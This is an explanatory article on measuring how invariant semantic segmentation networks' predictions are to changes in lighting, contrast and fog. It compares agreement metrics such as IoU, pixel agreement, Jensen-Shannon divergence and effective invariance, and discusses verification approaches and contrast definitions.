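# Measuring how invariant a segmentation network's predictions are to environmental change

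## What does it mean for a segmentation network to be invariant to its environment?

A semantic segmentation network is a neural network trained to give every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, car, pedestrian or sky. Self-driving cars and robots use these networks to map their surroundings, and the maps have to be accurate at noon and at dusk, in sunshine and in fog. Fog changes nearly every colour value in a photograph of a street, but the same pixels still show road. Here, an environmental change is a change of illumination, contrast or weather that doesn't alter the correct pixel labels. A network is invariant to such a change if the labels it predicts also stay the same.

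### From image to labels

The network takes an image as an array of colour values and outputs another array, with one score for each class at each pixel. The class with the highest score becomes the pixel's label. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, showed how to get such an output from networks built to classify whole images. They turned the last layers of a classifier into filters that slide over the image, so that the network produced a coarse grid of scores instead of a single answer. For the PASCAL VOC benchmark, each point of the grid had 21 scores, one for each class, including "background". A further layer enlarged the grid to the size of the image.

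Experiments on street scenes often use Cityscapes. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) photographed 50 cities, mostly German, from a moving car by day. They labelled 5,000 of the images in fine detail, with 19 classes counting towards the score. They deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, so the images can serve as a clean baseline for experiments on weather.

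### Scoring a prediction against the true labels

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels whose true class is $i$ and whose predicted class is $j$. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right label:

$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_i \sum_j n_{ij}}$$

Pixel accuracy gives more weight to classes that cover more of the image. If a car covers 1,000 pixels of a 100,000-pixel image, and a network labels the whole car "road" and everything else correctly, the network's pixel accuracy is still 99%.

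Intersection over union (IoU) treats each class separately. For the class "car", take the pixels that are car and the pixels that the network labels car; IoU is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. In symbols,

$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{TP_c}{TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}$$

where $TP_c$ counts the pixels of class $c$ that received the label $c$, $FP_c$ the pixels of other classes that received it, and $FN_c$ the pixels of class $c$ that received some other label. The missed car has an IoU of 0. Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average over all $C$ classes:

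$$\text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \text{IoU}_c$$

The two scores can differ widely. Long and colleagues' best network reached 90.3% pixel accuracy and 62.7% mIoU on the same PASCAL images. Both scores measure accuracy in the broad sense, since both compare a prediction with the true labels.

Papers apply the mIoU formula in different ways. Cordts and colleagues add up the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, and they ignore pixels that annotators marked "void" because the right label was unclear. *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026) also pools the counts, but it keeps void as one of 32 classes and gives a zero to any class that occurs in neither the truth nor the prediction. A perfect labelling of a test set that lacks one class would then score 31/32, or 96.9%. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*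 (2025), which deals with images of the Martian surface, computes mIoU separately for each image. These choices are all defensible, but figures computed under different ones should not be compared.

mIoU is also fairly blind to detail. When Long and colleagues shrank the true PASCAL labels by a factor of 8, enlarged them again and scored the result against the originals, it still got 96.4%. Small objects suffer in a similar way. Cordts and colleagues point out that pooled IoU leans towards objects that cover a large area, which is awkward where the objects of most interest are people and vehicles, some of them far away. They therefore report a second version that gives the pixels of small objects more weight.

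### Invariance and equivariance

Write $x$ for the original image, $T$ for the environmental change, $T(x)$ for the modified image and $f$ for the network, which takes an image to a map of labels. The network is invariant to $T$ if

$$f(T(x)) = f(x)$$

for every image $x$. *SegMatch* (2023), a method for segmenting surgical instruments, uses this definition, and *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) ties the property to a specified set of transformations. That qualification matters in practice: a network may be invariant to a modest dimming and not to fog, so the bare claim that it is "invariant" has no clear content. Engineers can put the same equation to work as a requirement. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) does so for software that recognises objects such as pedestrians, and names the presence of snow, the lighting level and the season among the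 things that might have to make no difference.

Plenty of changes should make a difference. If the whole image slides ten pixels to the left, a correct label map slides ten pixels to the left as well. This property is equivariance:

$$f(T(x)) = T(f(x))$$

*Investigating Shift Equivalence of Convolutional Neural Networks in Industrial Defect Segmentation* (2023) sets the two equations side by side. A classifier that only has to answer "cat" should give the same answer wherever the cat sits, so it needs invariance to shifts, whereas a segmentation network needs equivariance. *PiCIE* (2021) has the example of a house: the segmentation of a zoomed-in house should be a zoomed-in version of the original segmentation. In the more general form found in *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), the output may change in a different way from the input, as long as the one change fixes the other. Invariance is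 then the special case in which the output does not change at all. (The same work warns that signal-processing textbooks routinely write "shift-invariance" when they mean equivariance.)

For segmentation the dividing line runs between photometric changes, which alter colour and brightness in place, and geometric changes, which move things about. Grubišić, Oršić and Šegvić (2021), in *Revisiting Consistency for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, want a network to be invariant to the photometric kind and equivariant to the geometric kind, and they train on both at once. If $P$ is a photometric change and $G$ a geometric one, their target amounts to

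$$f(G(P(x))) = G(f(x))$$

The combined equation describes what happens when someone photographs a street on a clear day and again in the rain. The camera will rarely be in exactly the same spot, so the second picture contains a small $G$ as well as the weather. A pixel-by-pixel comparison that doesn't undo $G$ will count the camera's movement as a failure of the network. A clean comparison needs an aligned pair, meaning two images of one scene whose pixels correspond but whose conditions differ. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026) names the shortage of accurately paired and labelled real images as a major difficulty for work on bad weather.

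The definition above concerns only labels, which can stay the same even when the scores behind them change a lot. For example, if the score for "car" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while "road" rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the label is still "car". *Condition-Invariant Semantic Segmentation* (Sakaridis, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to produce similar internal features, the intermediate values from which it computes the labels, for two versions of a scene. Requiring these features to be identical would be stricter than requiring identical labels, since identical features guarantee identical labels but different features can also produce the same labels.

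### A car in fog

Real networks almost never satisfy the equation exactly, since one changed pixel in the prediction is enough to break it, so it is more useful to measure the degree of invariance. In *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024) measure it as the IoU between a network's predictions on the original and modified images. This type of score measures prediction agreement, because it compares two predictions with each other without using the true labels.

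In the same paper they argue that driving models must perform excellently despite changes in light and weather, "i.e. they have to be invariant under these changes". The "i.e." equates excellent performance with invariance too quickly. Given a photograph of a street with a car in it, and the same photograph with fog added, we can ask three separate questions about the network's labels for the car.

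| Question | What one compares | True labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the prediction right? | The prediction in fog with the true labels | Yes |
| Does it stay right? | Accuracy in fog with accuracy in clear air | Yes |
| Does it stay the same? | The prediction in fog with the prediction in clear air | No |

A network's predictions can change even when its accuracy doesn't. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels. In clear air, the network labels 900 of them "car" and mistakes the 100 pixels of the roof for sky. In fog, it gets the roof right but mistakes 100 pixels around the wheels for road. It labels no pixel outside the car as "car" in either image. The IoU for "car" is 0.9 both times, so accuracy is unchanged, but 200 pixels have changed their label and the IoU between the two predictions is only 800/1,000, or 0.8.

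How much errors can migrate in this way depends on how many there are. Two predictions can differ only on pixels where at least one of them is wrong. A network with the 90.3% pixel accuracy quoted above is wrong on 9.7% of pixels, so its labels could change on anywhere from 0% to 19.4% of pixels while its accuracy stayed the same. A network with perfect accuracy in both conditions is necessarily invariant.

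Accuracy can be compared across conditions without pairing scenes, so it is easier to study whether a network stays accurate than whether its predictions stay the same. Cordts and colleagues found that a network scored 3.8 percentage points higher on test images from the end of the year than on the whole test set. They suspected that the softer light of a cloudy autumn was the cause, and images taken at low temperatures did score 4.5 points higher. This is decent evidence that light affects accuracy. But the images show different streets on different days, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the network would have labeled any particular car differently in different light.

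### The network that labels everything "road"

It is easy to build a network that is invariant but not accurate. For example, a network that ignores its input and labels every pixel "road" satisfies $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ for every image and every change, including fog and darkness. If road makes up 40% of the pixels in a test set, the network's pixel accuracy is 40%. Its IoU is 0.4 for road and 0 for each of the other 18 Cityscapes classes, which gives an mIoU of 2.1%. These scores are the same in any weather, as long as the true labels don't change. Measuring how much the network's predictions or accuracy change therefore won't reveal the problem unless its original accuracy is also measured.

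Cordts and colleagues tested a more refined constant predictor as a control. They found the most common label at each position in the training images and used the resulting map as the prediction for every test image. The map reflects the fact that road tends to lie at the bottom of the frame and sky at the top. It scored 10.1% mIoU, against 65.3% for the best of their own trained networks.

Training that rewards a real network for consistent outputs on different versions of an image can push it towards giving the same output for all images, since that also satisfies the objective. Grubišić and colleagues note this danger, and add that altering both versions of the image sometimes teaches a network to put all altered pixels into a single class. In their setting, the ordinary training on labelled images counteracts this tendency.

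Both properties matter for driving. In 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) stepped up an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras, according to an agency statement in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine incidents in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, and quotes the agency as finding that the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". The agency's main concern is whether the system warns its driver in time, and the reports do not describe how Tesla's software labels pixels, so the case is not a measurement of a segmentation network. But the quoted phrase covers two different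 faults. Losing track of a vehicle as the view worsens is a failure of invariance, whereas never detecting it could be an error that stays the same as conditions change.

### The correct labels must not change

All of this requires that $y(T(x)) = y(x)$, where $y(x)$ is the correct labeling of image $x$. Where this condition fails, an unchanged prediction is a mistake, but a score of prediction agreement counts it as a success. Sakaridis and colleagues rely on the same condition when they ask for identical outputs on two versions of a scene, because both versions have the same true labels.

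Darkening a photograph with software doesn't change the correct labels, at least while the objects remain visible. In real photographs of the same place, the scene itself can change. Between August and January, a parked car may have driven off, and snow may have buried the kerb that separated road from pavement. A network should change its labels where this happens.

*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026), which studies models that predict what happens when a robot acts, distinguishes transformations that only rewrite the input from those that change what can be known from it. Forcing equal outputs is harmless when the input is only rewritten, but it damages predictions when information has been lost. The invariance score does not distinguish these cases. The paper also proves that a predictor forced to give one answer for every version of an input can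 do no better than the best predictor that sees only the least informative version. By the same reasoning, a segmentation network exactly invariant to fog so dense that the labels can't be recovered would have to label the clear image as badly as the foggy one.

Human annotators don't fully agree on the correct labels. Cordts and colleagues had different annotators label the same 30 images twice, and the two labellings agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% after excluding pixels that either annotator had marked void. Copying the original image's labels onto the modified image keeps this disagreement out of the comparison. If someone labels the modified image afresh, a few per cent of the pixel labels may change even though nothing in the street has changed.

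## How is the agreement between two predictions measured?

The simplest way to compare two predictions is to count the pixels on which they match. Let $f(x)_i$ be the label of pixel $i$ in the original image, $f(T(x))_i$ its label in the modified image, and $N$ the number of pixels. Then

$$\text{pixel agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(T(x))_i = f(x)_i\big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. *Mitigating Distributional Shift in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation from Unlabelled Data* (2024) computes this share over batches of unlabelled images and uses it to set a confidence threshold. If 80% of the pixels have the same label in both versions of the images, then 80% of the pixels pass as certain. (They need not be the same 80%.)

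IoU and mIoU can also measure agreement, with the original prediction in place of the true labels. *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2021) computes mIoU between two networks' predictions for the same image to find the images on which the networks disagree most. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues use IoU to compare one network's predictions for two images, which is the comparison needed here. The score is symmetric, so swapping the two predictions doesn't change any IoU.

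Suppose a network labels 100 pixels, 60 as road, 20 as car and 20 as vegetation. After the environmental change, it labels 8 of the car pixels as vegetation and the other 92 pixels as before.

| Label on the original image | Road after | Car after | Vegetation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| Vegetation | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Pixel agreement is 92/100, or 0.92. The IoU is 60/60 = 1 for road, 12/20 = 0.60 for car and 20/28 = 0.71 for vegetation, so mIoU is 0.77. mIoU is lower because the 8 pixels that change from car to vegetation are only 8% of the image but 40% of the car. They also lower the IoU of two classes, by reducing the intersection for car and enlarging the union for vegetation.

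In practice, both scores are above zero even for chance agreement. If the pixels of the modified prediction were shuffled at random, about 44% of them would still match, because both maps are mostly road. Predictions for two unrelated streets would probably match more often than that, because streets share a layout. Comparing each prediction with the prediction for a different street is an easy way to find the score above which agreement is informative.

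### Small classes, absent classes and borders

Now suppose that one of the 60 road pixels was labeled "pedestrian" in the original image and "road" in the modified one. Pixel agreement drops only from 0.92 to 0.91, but the pedestrian class enters the average with an IoU of 0, and mIoU drops from 0.77 to 0.57. The score is the same whether the pixel showed a distant person or was a speck of noise in the original prediction, though such a large penalty is reasonable only in the first case.

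A class that appears in neither prediction has an IoU of 0/0. If the network in the first version of the example can predict the 19 Cityscapes classes, this happens for 16 of them. Skipping these classes gives an mIoU of 0.77, counting each as 0 gives 0.12, and counting each as 1, because the two predictions agree that it is absent, gives 0.96. The formula in *Exposing Semantic Segmentation Failures via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* divides by the full number of classes but doesn't specify how to treat absent ones. Skipping them seems the most sensible rule for a single pair of images, but the number of classes in the average then varies from pair to pair, so a paper should state its rule.

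Disagreement at object borders also lowers IoU more for small objects. If one prediction outlines a car one pixel smaller on every side than the other does, the IoU is 0.96 for a car of 100 × 100 pixels and 0.64 for a car of 10 × 10 pixels.

Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021) suggest in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* that such flips may not matter much on the road. They discuss errors against the true labels, but their reasoning applies equally to changed labels. A border pixel can flip to the class on the other side of the border without harm if the software that plans the car's path keeps a wide enough margin around every object. An isolated pixel also covers little physical space. In their example, a camera image of 1,080 rows covers a height of 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so each pixel covers about 0.93 cm of height. A dense cluster of wrong pixels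 in the vehicle's immediate path deserves far more attention than the same number scattered around the frame.

Cheng and colleagues turn this into a check. It drops errors outside a critical region of the image, then border errors where the predicted class is the true label of an adjacent pixel. Finally, it slides a square window over the remaining errors and fails if the share of wrong pixels in the window ever exceeds a threshold. They show that one window size isn't enough, using a pattern of errors that fills at most 1/4 of any 2 × 2 window but 4/9 of a 3 × 3 window. With a threshold of 0.4, this pattern passes at the smaller size and fails at the larger. Replacing the true labels with the original prediction throughout would turn the check into a test of agreement.

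Leaving out all border pixels is cruder. A lamp post three pixels wide loses two thirds of its width if the evaluator ignores the outermost pixel on each side. Without true labels, the evaluator also has to choose between two borders, one from each prediction.

Seemingly minor choices like these make published scores hard to compare. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), which studies shifts of the image rather than lighting, reports mIoU and a segmentation consistency score that ignores boundary pixels. An earlier paper had introduced the consistency score without releasing code for it, so the researchers ran their own implementation on that paper's network instead of relying on its published figures.

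Agreement scores can also either pool the pixel counts over all test images, as *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020) does for ordinary mIoU, or average over images. Suppose a network labels 1,000 pixels as car in one street image and 10 in another, and in fog it still labels all of the 1,000 as car but none of the 10. The two IoUs are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5, while pooling the counts gives 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. Since invariance is a condition on every image, IoU per image is usually more informative, and it lets one report the worst images as well as the average. Pooling gives steadier figures for rare classes.

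All these scores treat every changed label as a loss. *Segmentation Consistency Training* (2022), a method for medical images, counts only the predictions that changed under a perturbation "but should not have", which requires the true masks. This correction matters for perturbations that move or deform the image. Environmental change does neither, so the correction is unnecessary here.

### Comparing the class probabilities

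Labels hide how close a decision was. Segmentation networks usually convert their class scores at each pixel into probabilities that add up to 1, with a function known as softmax, and one can compare these probabilities instead of the labels. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For probabilities $p$ on the original image and $q$ on the modified one, let $m = (p+q)/2$ be their average. Then

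$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

A lower divergence means more agreement. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are equal, and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if no class has a nonzero probability in both.

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, argue that this is a poor measure of invariance, because it takes no explicit account of which class came out on top or how confident the network was. They propose effective invariance (EI) instead. Let $\hat{y}$ and $\hat{y}_t$ be the predicted classes on the original and modified images, and $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_t$ the probabilities of those classes, which serve as confidences. Then

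$$\text{EI} = \begin{cases} \sqrt{\hat{p}\,\hat{p}_t} & \text{if } \hat{y} = \hat{y}_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An image classifier gives one answer per image, so EI is averaged over the test images. For a segmentation network, EI would be computed at each pixel and averaged over pixels, so large classes would dominate the average, as they do in pixel agreement.

Deng and colleagues construct two cases in which the predicted class stays the same but the two measures give opposite rankings. EI is higher when the network is confident (0.630) than when it is unsure (0.112), so it ranks the confident network as more invariant. The divergence is lower for the unsure network (0.019) than for the confident one (0.076), so it ranks the unsure network as more invariant. Deng and colleagues consider EI's ranking correct.

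The published EI of 0.112 looks too low. The example shows four classes, and the most probable of four classes has a probability of at least 0.25. If those are all the classes, EI can't be below 0.25 when the labels match. The published value would fit if the example left out the square root or showed only four of many classes. The ranking is the same either way, so the argument doesn't depend on this value.

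We can test the argument on four invented pixels with two classes, car and road. The last column shows a variant that Deng and colleagues include in their comparisons. It equals 1 minus the difference between the two confidences if the labels match, and 0 otherwise.

| Probability of "car", original → modified | Label | JS divergence (lower = more agreement) | EI | Match with confidence difference |
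|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 → 0.60 | Stays car | 0.063 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 → 0.55 | Stays car | 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | Changes to road | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 → 0.05 | Changes to road | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Their complaint about the divergence is partly right. The pixel that goes from 0.51 to 0.49 changes its label, yet its divergence is about 300 times smaller than that of the pixel that goes from 0.90 to 0.60 and is still labelled a car. The divergence therefore doesn't show whether a label has changed. But it does distinguish a near-tie from a complete reversal, as in the last two rows, while EI is 0 for both.

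Deng and colleagues' treatment of confidence is harder to accept, because they want invariance to be high "if and only if" the network is highly confident in predicting the same class. The pixel that stays at 0.55 fully meets the definition of invariance, and its probabilities don't change, but its EI is lower than that of the pixel whose probability fell by a third. The problem is clearest when the transformation changes nothing ($T(x) = x$). Every network is then invariant by definition, pixel agreement is 1 and the divergence is 0, but EI equals the network's average confidence.

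It is also easy to change a network's confidence without changing any label. Doubling all the class scores before the softmax leaves the same class with the highest score but pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. For the pixel in the first row, this raises EI from 0.73 to 0.83. The divergence has the same problem, rising from 0.063 to 0.098. Two networks that produce identical label maps in every kind of weather can therefore have quite different EI scores.

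EI combines stability and confidence in one number. Deng and colleagues also prefer it because it correlates better with accuracy, but that is a reason to use it for predicting accuracy, not for measuring invariance. The variant in the last column is closer to the definition of invariance, since it equals 1 for a network whose predictions do not change at all. It is clearer still to report label agreement and average confidence separately.

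With more than two versions of an image, one can measure their spread. *PCDAL* (2023), a method for choosing which medical images to send to annotators, takes the predictions for an image and three perturbed copies, and computes at each pixel

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(P_i - \bar{P}\right)^2$$

where $P_i$ is the prediction for version $i$ and $\bar{P}$ the average of the four. The mean over all pixels is the score for the image. If the probability of "car" at a pixel is 0.9 in three versions and 0.5 in the fourth, the spread is 0.03. The original image has no special role in this formula, which suits the choice of images for annotation. It suits a question such as "does fog change the prediction?" less well, because the score doesn't identify the version that caused the spread.

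### Comparing internal features

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* contrasts measures on the final output with measures on the network's internal features, which it calls activations. The most direct internal measure is the distance between the activations for the original image and those for the modified one. However, this distance depends on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary. Multiplying all the values in a layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on them by 10 increases the distance tenfold without changing the labels.

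Normalised variance avoids this problem. It uses a table of a single activation's values, with a row for each image and a column for each condition, such as noon, dusk and fog. Variance along a row reflects the change of conditions, and variance down a column reflects the difference between scenes. Normalised variance is the ratio of typical row variance to typical column variance, which does not depend on the activation's scale. A ratio near 0 means that conditions affect the activation much less than the content of the scene does. Dividing by column variance also prevents an activation that is 0 for every image from being scored as perfectly invariant. Like the network that labels everything "road", such an activation is stable only because it ignores its input. Its row and column variances are both 0, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

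*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* also reviews a 2009 measure by Goodfellow and colleagues. An activation "fires" when it exceeds its own threshold, and the measure divides its firing rate on transformed images by its firing rate on images in general. They chose each threshold so that the activation fires on 1% of the samples. The paper objects that nothing justifies the 1%, that finding the threshold requires storing and sorting all the values, and that firing is not a very meaningful notion in modern networks.

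The experiments in that paper cover image classifiers under rotation, scaling and translation, on two sets of small images. Retraining a network from different random starting weights barely affected the pattern of internal invariance, but the pattern did change with the dataset and the transformation. A layer's stability under rotation may therefore be weak evidence of its stability in fog.

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compute their IoU from two final predictions, so like the measures above, it compares output labels rather than internal features. They nevertheless describe it as the length of a step in the network's "inner representation".

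A small change in a network's features can change a pixel's label, while a large one can leave it the same. Suppose the last layer compares two features and picks "car" if the first is larger and "road" if the second is. A change from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) moves the features by a distance of only 0.014 but changes the label from car to road. A change from (10, 1) to (5, 1) moves them by a distance of 5, and the label remains car. Even identical features in one layer may not guarantee identical labels. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues use U-Nets, in which skip connections carry the output of early layers directly to late ones. The deepest layer could therefore respond identically to the original and modified images while differences between them reach later layers through the skip connections.

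Feature measures can't replace a comparison of the predicted labels, but they are useful for diagnosis. If fog changes the labels, comparing normalised variance layer by layer shows where in the network the effect of fog persists and where it fades.

### From one change to a range of changes

Each of these scores compares two images, but fog and darkness come in degrees. Write $T_s$ for a change of severity $s$, with $s = 0$ for no change. The agreement curve is

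$$A(s) = \text{average over images } x \text{ of the agreement between } f(T_s(x)) \text{ and } f(x)$$

with any of the label scores above as the measure of agreement. The curve starts at 1, and one can summarise it by its mean over a range of severities or by its lowest point. The two summaries can rank networks differently. Suppose network A has agreements of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 at five levels of fog, while network B has 0.97 at the first four levels and 0.37 at the fifth. Both have a mean of 0.85. Network B is the better choice if the fifth level never occurs where the car drives, and a dangerous one if it does.

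The mean also depends on how the severities are spaced. If a benchmark added three more levels of light fog, network B's mean would rise to 0.90 and network A's would also rise, even though neither network had changed. A report of mean agreement should therefore list the severities used. The lowest point is less sensitive to spacing, but it depends heavily on where the range ends.

A high curve can hide a lot of instability among individual pixels. If a different 5% of the pixels lose their original label at each of five severities and recover it at the others, agreement is 0.95 at every severity, but only 75% of the pixels keep their label throughout. The 75% may be the more relevant number for a vehicle driving into thickening fog, because labels that flicker on and off are hard for the planning software to use.

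Another measure is the smallest severity at which each pixel's label changes. The share of pixels for which this severity is above $s$ is the share that keep the same label at every severity up to $s$. Unlike the agreement curve, this share cannot rise as $s$ increases.

Cheng and colleagues define the smallest flip for a much wider class of changes. For each pixel, it is the smallest perturbation of the whole image that changes that pixel's predicted label, where size means the largest change to any single colour value. They also define a worst case for the image as the largest share of correctly labelled pixels that one perturbation of size at most $\Delta$ can make wrong. Because the perturbation may have any pattern, including patterns that no weather would produce, this worst case is a pessimistic guide to fog or dusk. It also depends on the true labels. Counting the pixels that keep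 their original predicted label, instead of the correct ones, would turn it into a measure of agreement.

### Verifying a whole range

A test covers only the severities that someone tries. Formal verification aims to give an exact answer for every modified image in a specified set, by calculating what the network can output. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied this to a prototype from Airbus. The prototype is a classifier rather than a segmentation network, and it sorts images into aircraft, vehicle, person or none of these.

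Elboher and colleagues model a brightness change by adding one number $b$, between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, to every pixel. They added an input to the network that feeds $b$ into all the pixels at once, then had a solver search for a value of $b$ that changes the class. If the solver proves that there is none, the class stays the same over the entire continuous range. A prediction that is stable over one range is also stable over any smaller range inside it, and a failure in a small range is also a failure in any larger range that contains it. Elboher and colleagues used this to skip about 60% of the solver runs.

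The method still required a lot of computation. The classifier took 32 × 32 greyscale images and had roughly 8,000 neurons. With a limit of 80 hours per image, the analysis of combined brightness and noise changes finished for 1,097 of the 1,145 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier was considerably more sensitive to noise, where each pixel may change separately, than to shifts of brightness or contrast, which affect the whole image.

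Segmentation networks are far larger and have a label to check at every pixel. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, tried two exact verification tools on three segmentation networks, and both ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB of RAM. Their method gives only a probabilistic guarantee. It sorts the pixels of an image into robust (the label stays the same under all perturbations), non-robust (the label differs from the original under all of them) and unknown. The robustness value is the percentage of robust pixels.

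The method randomly perturbs the image many times and records the network's class scores each time. It compresses the scores from 4,000 of these samples to fewer dimensions and uses them to build a region in the space of possible outputs. It then measures how far the outputs from another 8,000 samples fall outside this region and enlarges it accordingly. This gives a range of possible scores for every class at every pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the original class's range lies entirely above every other class's range, non-robust if a different class's range does, and unknown if the ranges overlap so that no class is clearly highest.

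With a confidence of 0.997, the region contains the network's output for at least 99.9% of the perturbations from the same distribution. The method sets the margin at the second-largest deviation among the 8,000 draws, so only one draw lies outside the region. If more than 1 in 1,000 perturbations fell outside, 8,000 draws would include about eight or more of them on average, and the chance of seeing at most one would be about 0.3%, which gives the confidence of 0.997. The guarantee covers all pixels at once, whereas separate 99.9% guarantees for each of several hundred thousand pixels would give no guarantee for the whole image.

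Hashemi and colleagues used this guarantee for three networks, with 200 test images per dataset.

| Network | Images | Image size | Parameters | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet1 | Chest X-rays | 512 × 512 | 14.8 million | 5.6 minutes |
| UNet2 | Retinal scans (OCTA-500) | 304 × 304 | 5.5 million | 9.8 minutes |
| BiSeNet | Street scenes (CamVid) | 720 × 960 | 12.5 million | 18.3 minutes |

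A test of how tight the bounds were used one street scene, BiSeNet, about 41,500 darkened pixels and a million fresh draws. About three draws in the million fell outside the predicted bounds, far fewer than the 1,000 the guarantee would allow. But the observed scores spanned only 53% of the predicted intervals, so the intervals were nearly twice as wide as they needed to be for those draws. Some of the pixels the method marks as unknown may therefore be stable.

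They also tested a fourth network, HRNetV2, on Cityscapes, with random noise across the whole image instead of darkening and a looser guarantee of 99% coverage. Less than 0.08% of the pixels remained unknown, compared with 5% to 39% for two earlier methods at the same noise levels. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the earlier guarantees apply to every perturbation up to a given size, though only for a smoothed version of the network. The new guarantee assumes that perturbations follow a uniform distribution and does not cover those outside the 99%.

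The darkening in these experiments differs a good deal from a change in daylight. Hashemi and colleagues randomly select pixels with an intensity above 150 (on a scale of 0 to 255) in every colour channel, and darken each channel of each selected pixel independently. In the examples they show, the selected pixels make up about 1% or 6% of the image. This scatters dark specks over bright surfaces and leaves shadows unchanged. Dusk dims neighbouring pixels together, affects dark areas as well as bright ones, and shifts colours across the whole scene. Speckled darkening is in this respect closer to noise than to dusk, and the Airbus classifier reacted quite differently to noise and to brightness.

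Random sampling widens the gap. The 41,500 selected pixels have about 124,000 channels, each darkened separately. If each amount comes from a uniform distribution, the average darkening in a draw will almost always be between 49% and 51% of the permitted range. A draw that darkens all the selected pixels strongly together, as a cloud would, will almost certainly not be among the 8,000, so the guarantee can hold even if the network fails on such a draw.

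The method of Hashemi and colleagues could also test a more realistic change, such as dimming the entire scene. They write the modified image as the original image $x$ plus a weighted sum of noise images. If the only noise image is $-x$ and its weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 0.5, the modified image is $(1-\lambda)x$, which is the original dimmed by up to half. The robust pixels would then be those that keep their labels at nearly all levels of dimming in that range, with the same two-layered guarantee.

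## How are lighting, contrast and fog changed by a known amount?

Software can change only the light or the weather in an image, by a known amount, to produce a version that aligns with the original. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues took 100 Cityscapes images and changed five properties: the mean luminance, the contrast between light and dark, the contrast between colours, and the hue and saturation of the light falling on the scene. For fog, they used Foggy Cityscapes, a set of Cityscapes images with simulated fog.

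They also sorted unmodified images by brightness and contrast and tested on the extremes, such as the darkest fifth. This avoids image processing, but the darkest images show different streets from the brightest ones, and the test can't include anything darker than the darkest image in the collection.

### Luminance and contrast

Brightening a pixel raises its red, green and blue values together, so these three channels are an awkward place to change brightness and colour separately. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues convert each image to an opponent colour space called ATD. Channel A runs from dark to light, T from red to green and D from yellow to blue. With $\mu_A$ for the mean of channel A over the image, and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a channel, they define achromatic and chromatic contrast as

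$$C_a = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\sigma_A}{\mu_A} \qquad\qquad C_{chro} = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_D^2}}{\mu_A}$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ makes the first formula agree with an older definition, Michelson contrast, for striped patterns whose luminance varies as a sine wave. The standard deviation of such a pattern is the wave's amplitude divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so $C_a$ is the amplitude divided by the mean.

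Suppose an image has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. Three operations that sound like "turning it down" have quite different effects:

| Operation on channel A | Mean | Standard deviation | Achromatic contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 0.424 |
| Multiply every value by 0.6 | 60 | 18 | 0.424 |
| Subtract 40 from every value | 60 | 30 | 0.707 |
| Shrink each value's distance from the mean to 0.6 of what it was | 100 | 18 | 0.255 |

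Multiplying every pixel by the same number changes the luminance but not the contrast, as dimming a lamp would. Subtracting a constant to reach the same mean raises the contrast by two thirds. The brightness change that Elboher and colleagues verified for the Airbus classifier adds one number to every pixel, so it also changes the contrast.

Chromatic contrast also has the mean luminance in its denominator, so multiplying only channel A by 0.6 raises chromatic contrast by two thirds even though T and D are unchanged. Keeping it constant requires multiplying T and D by 0.6 too.

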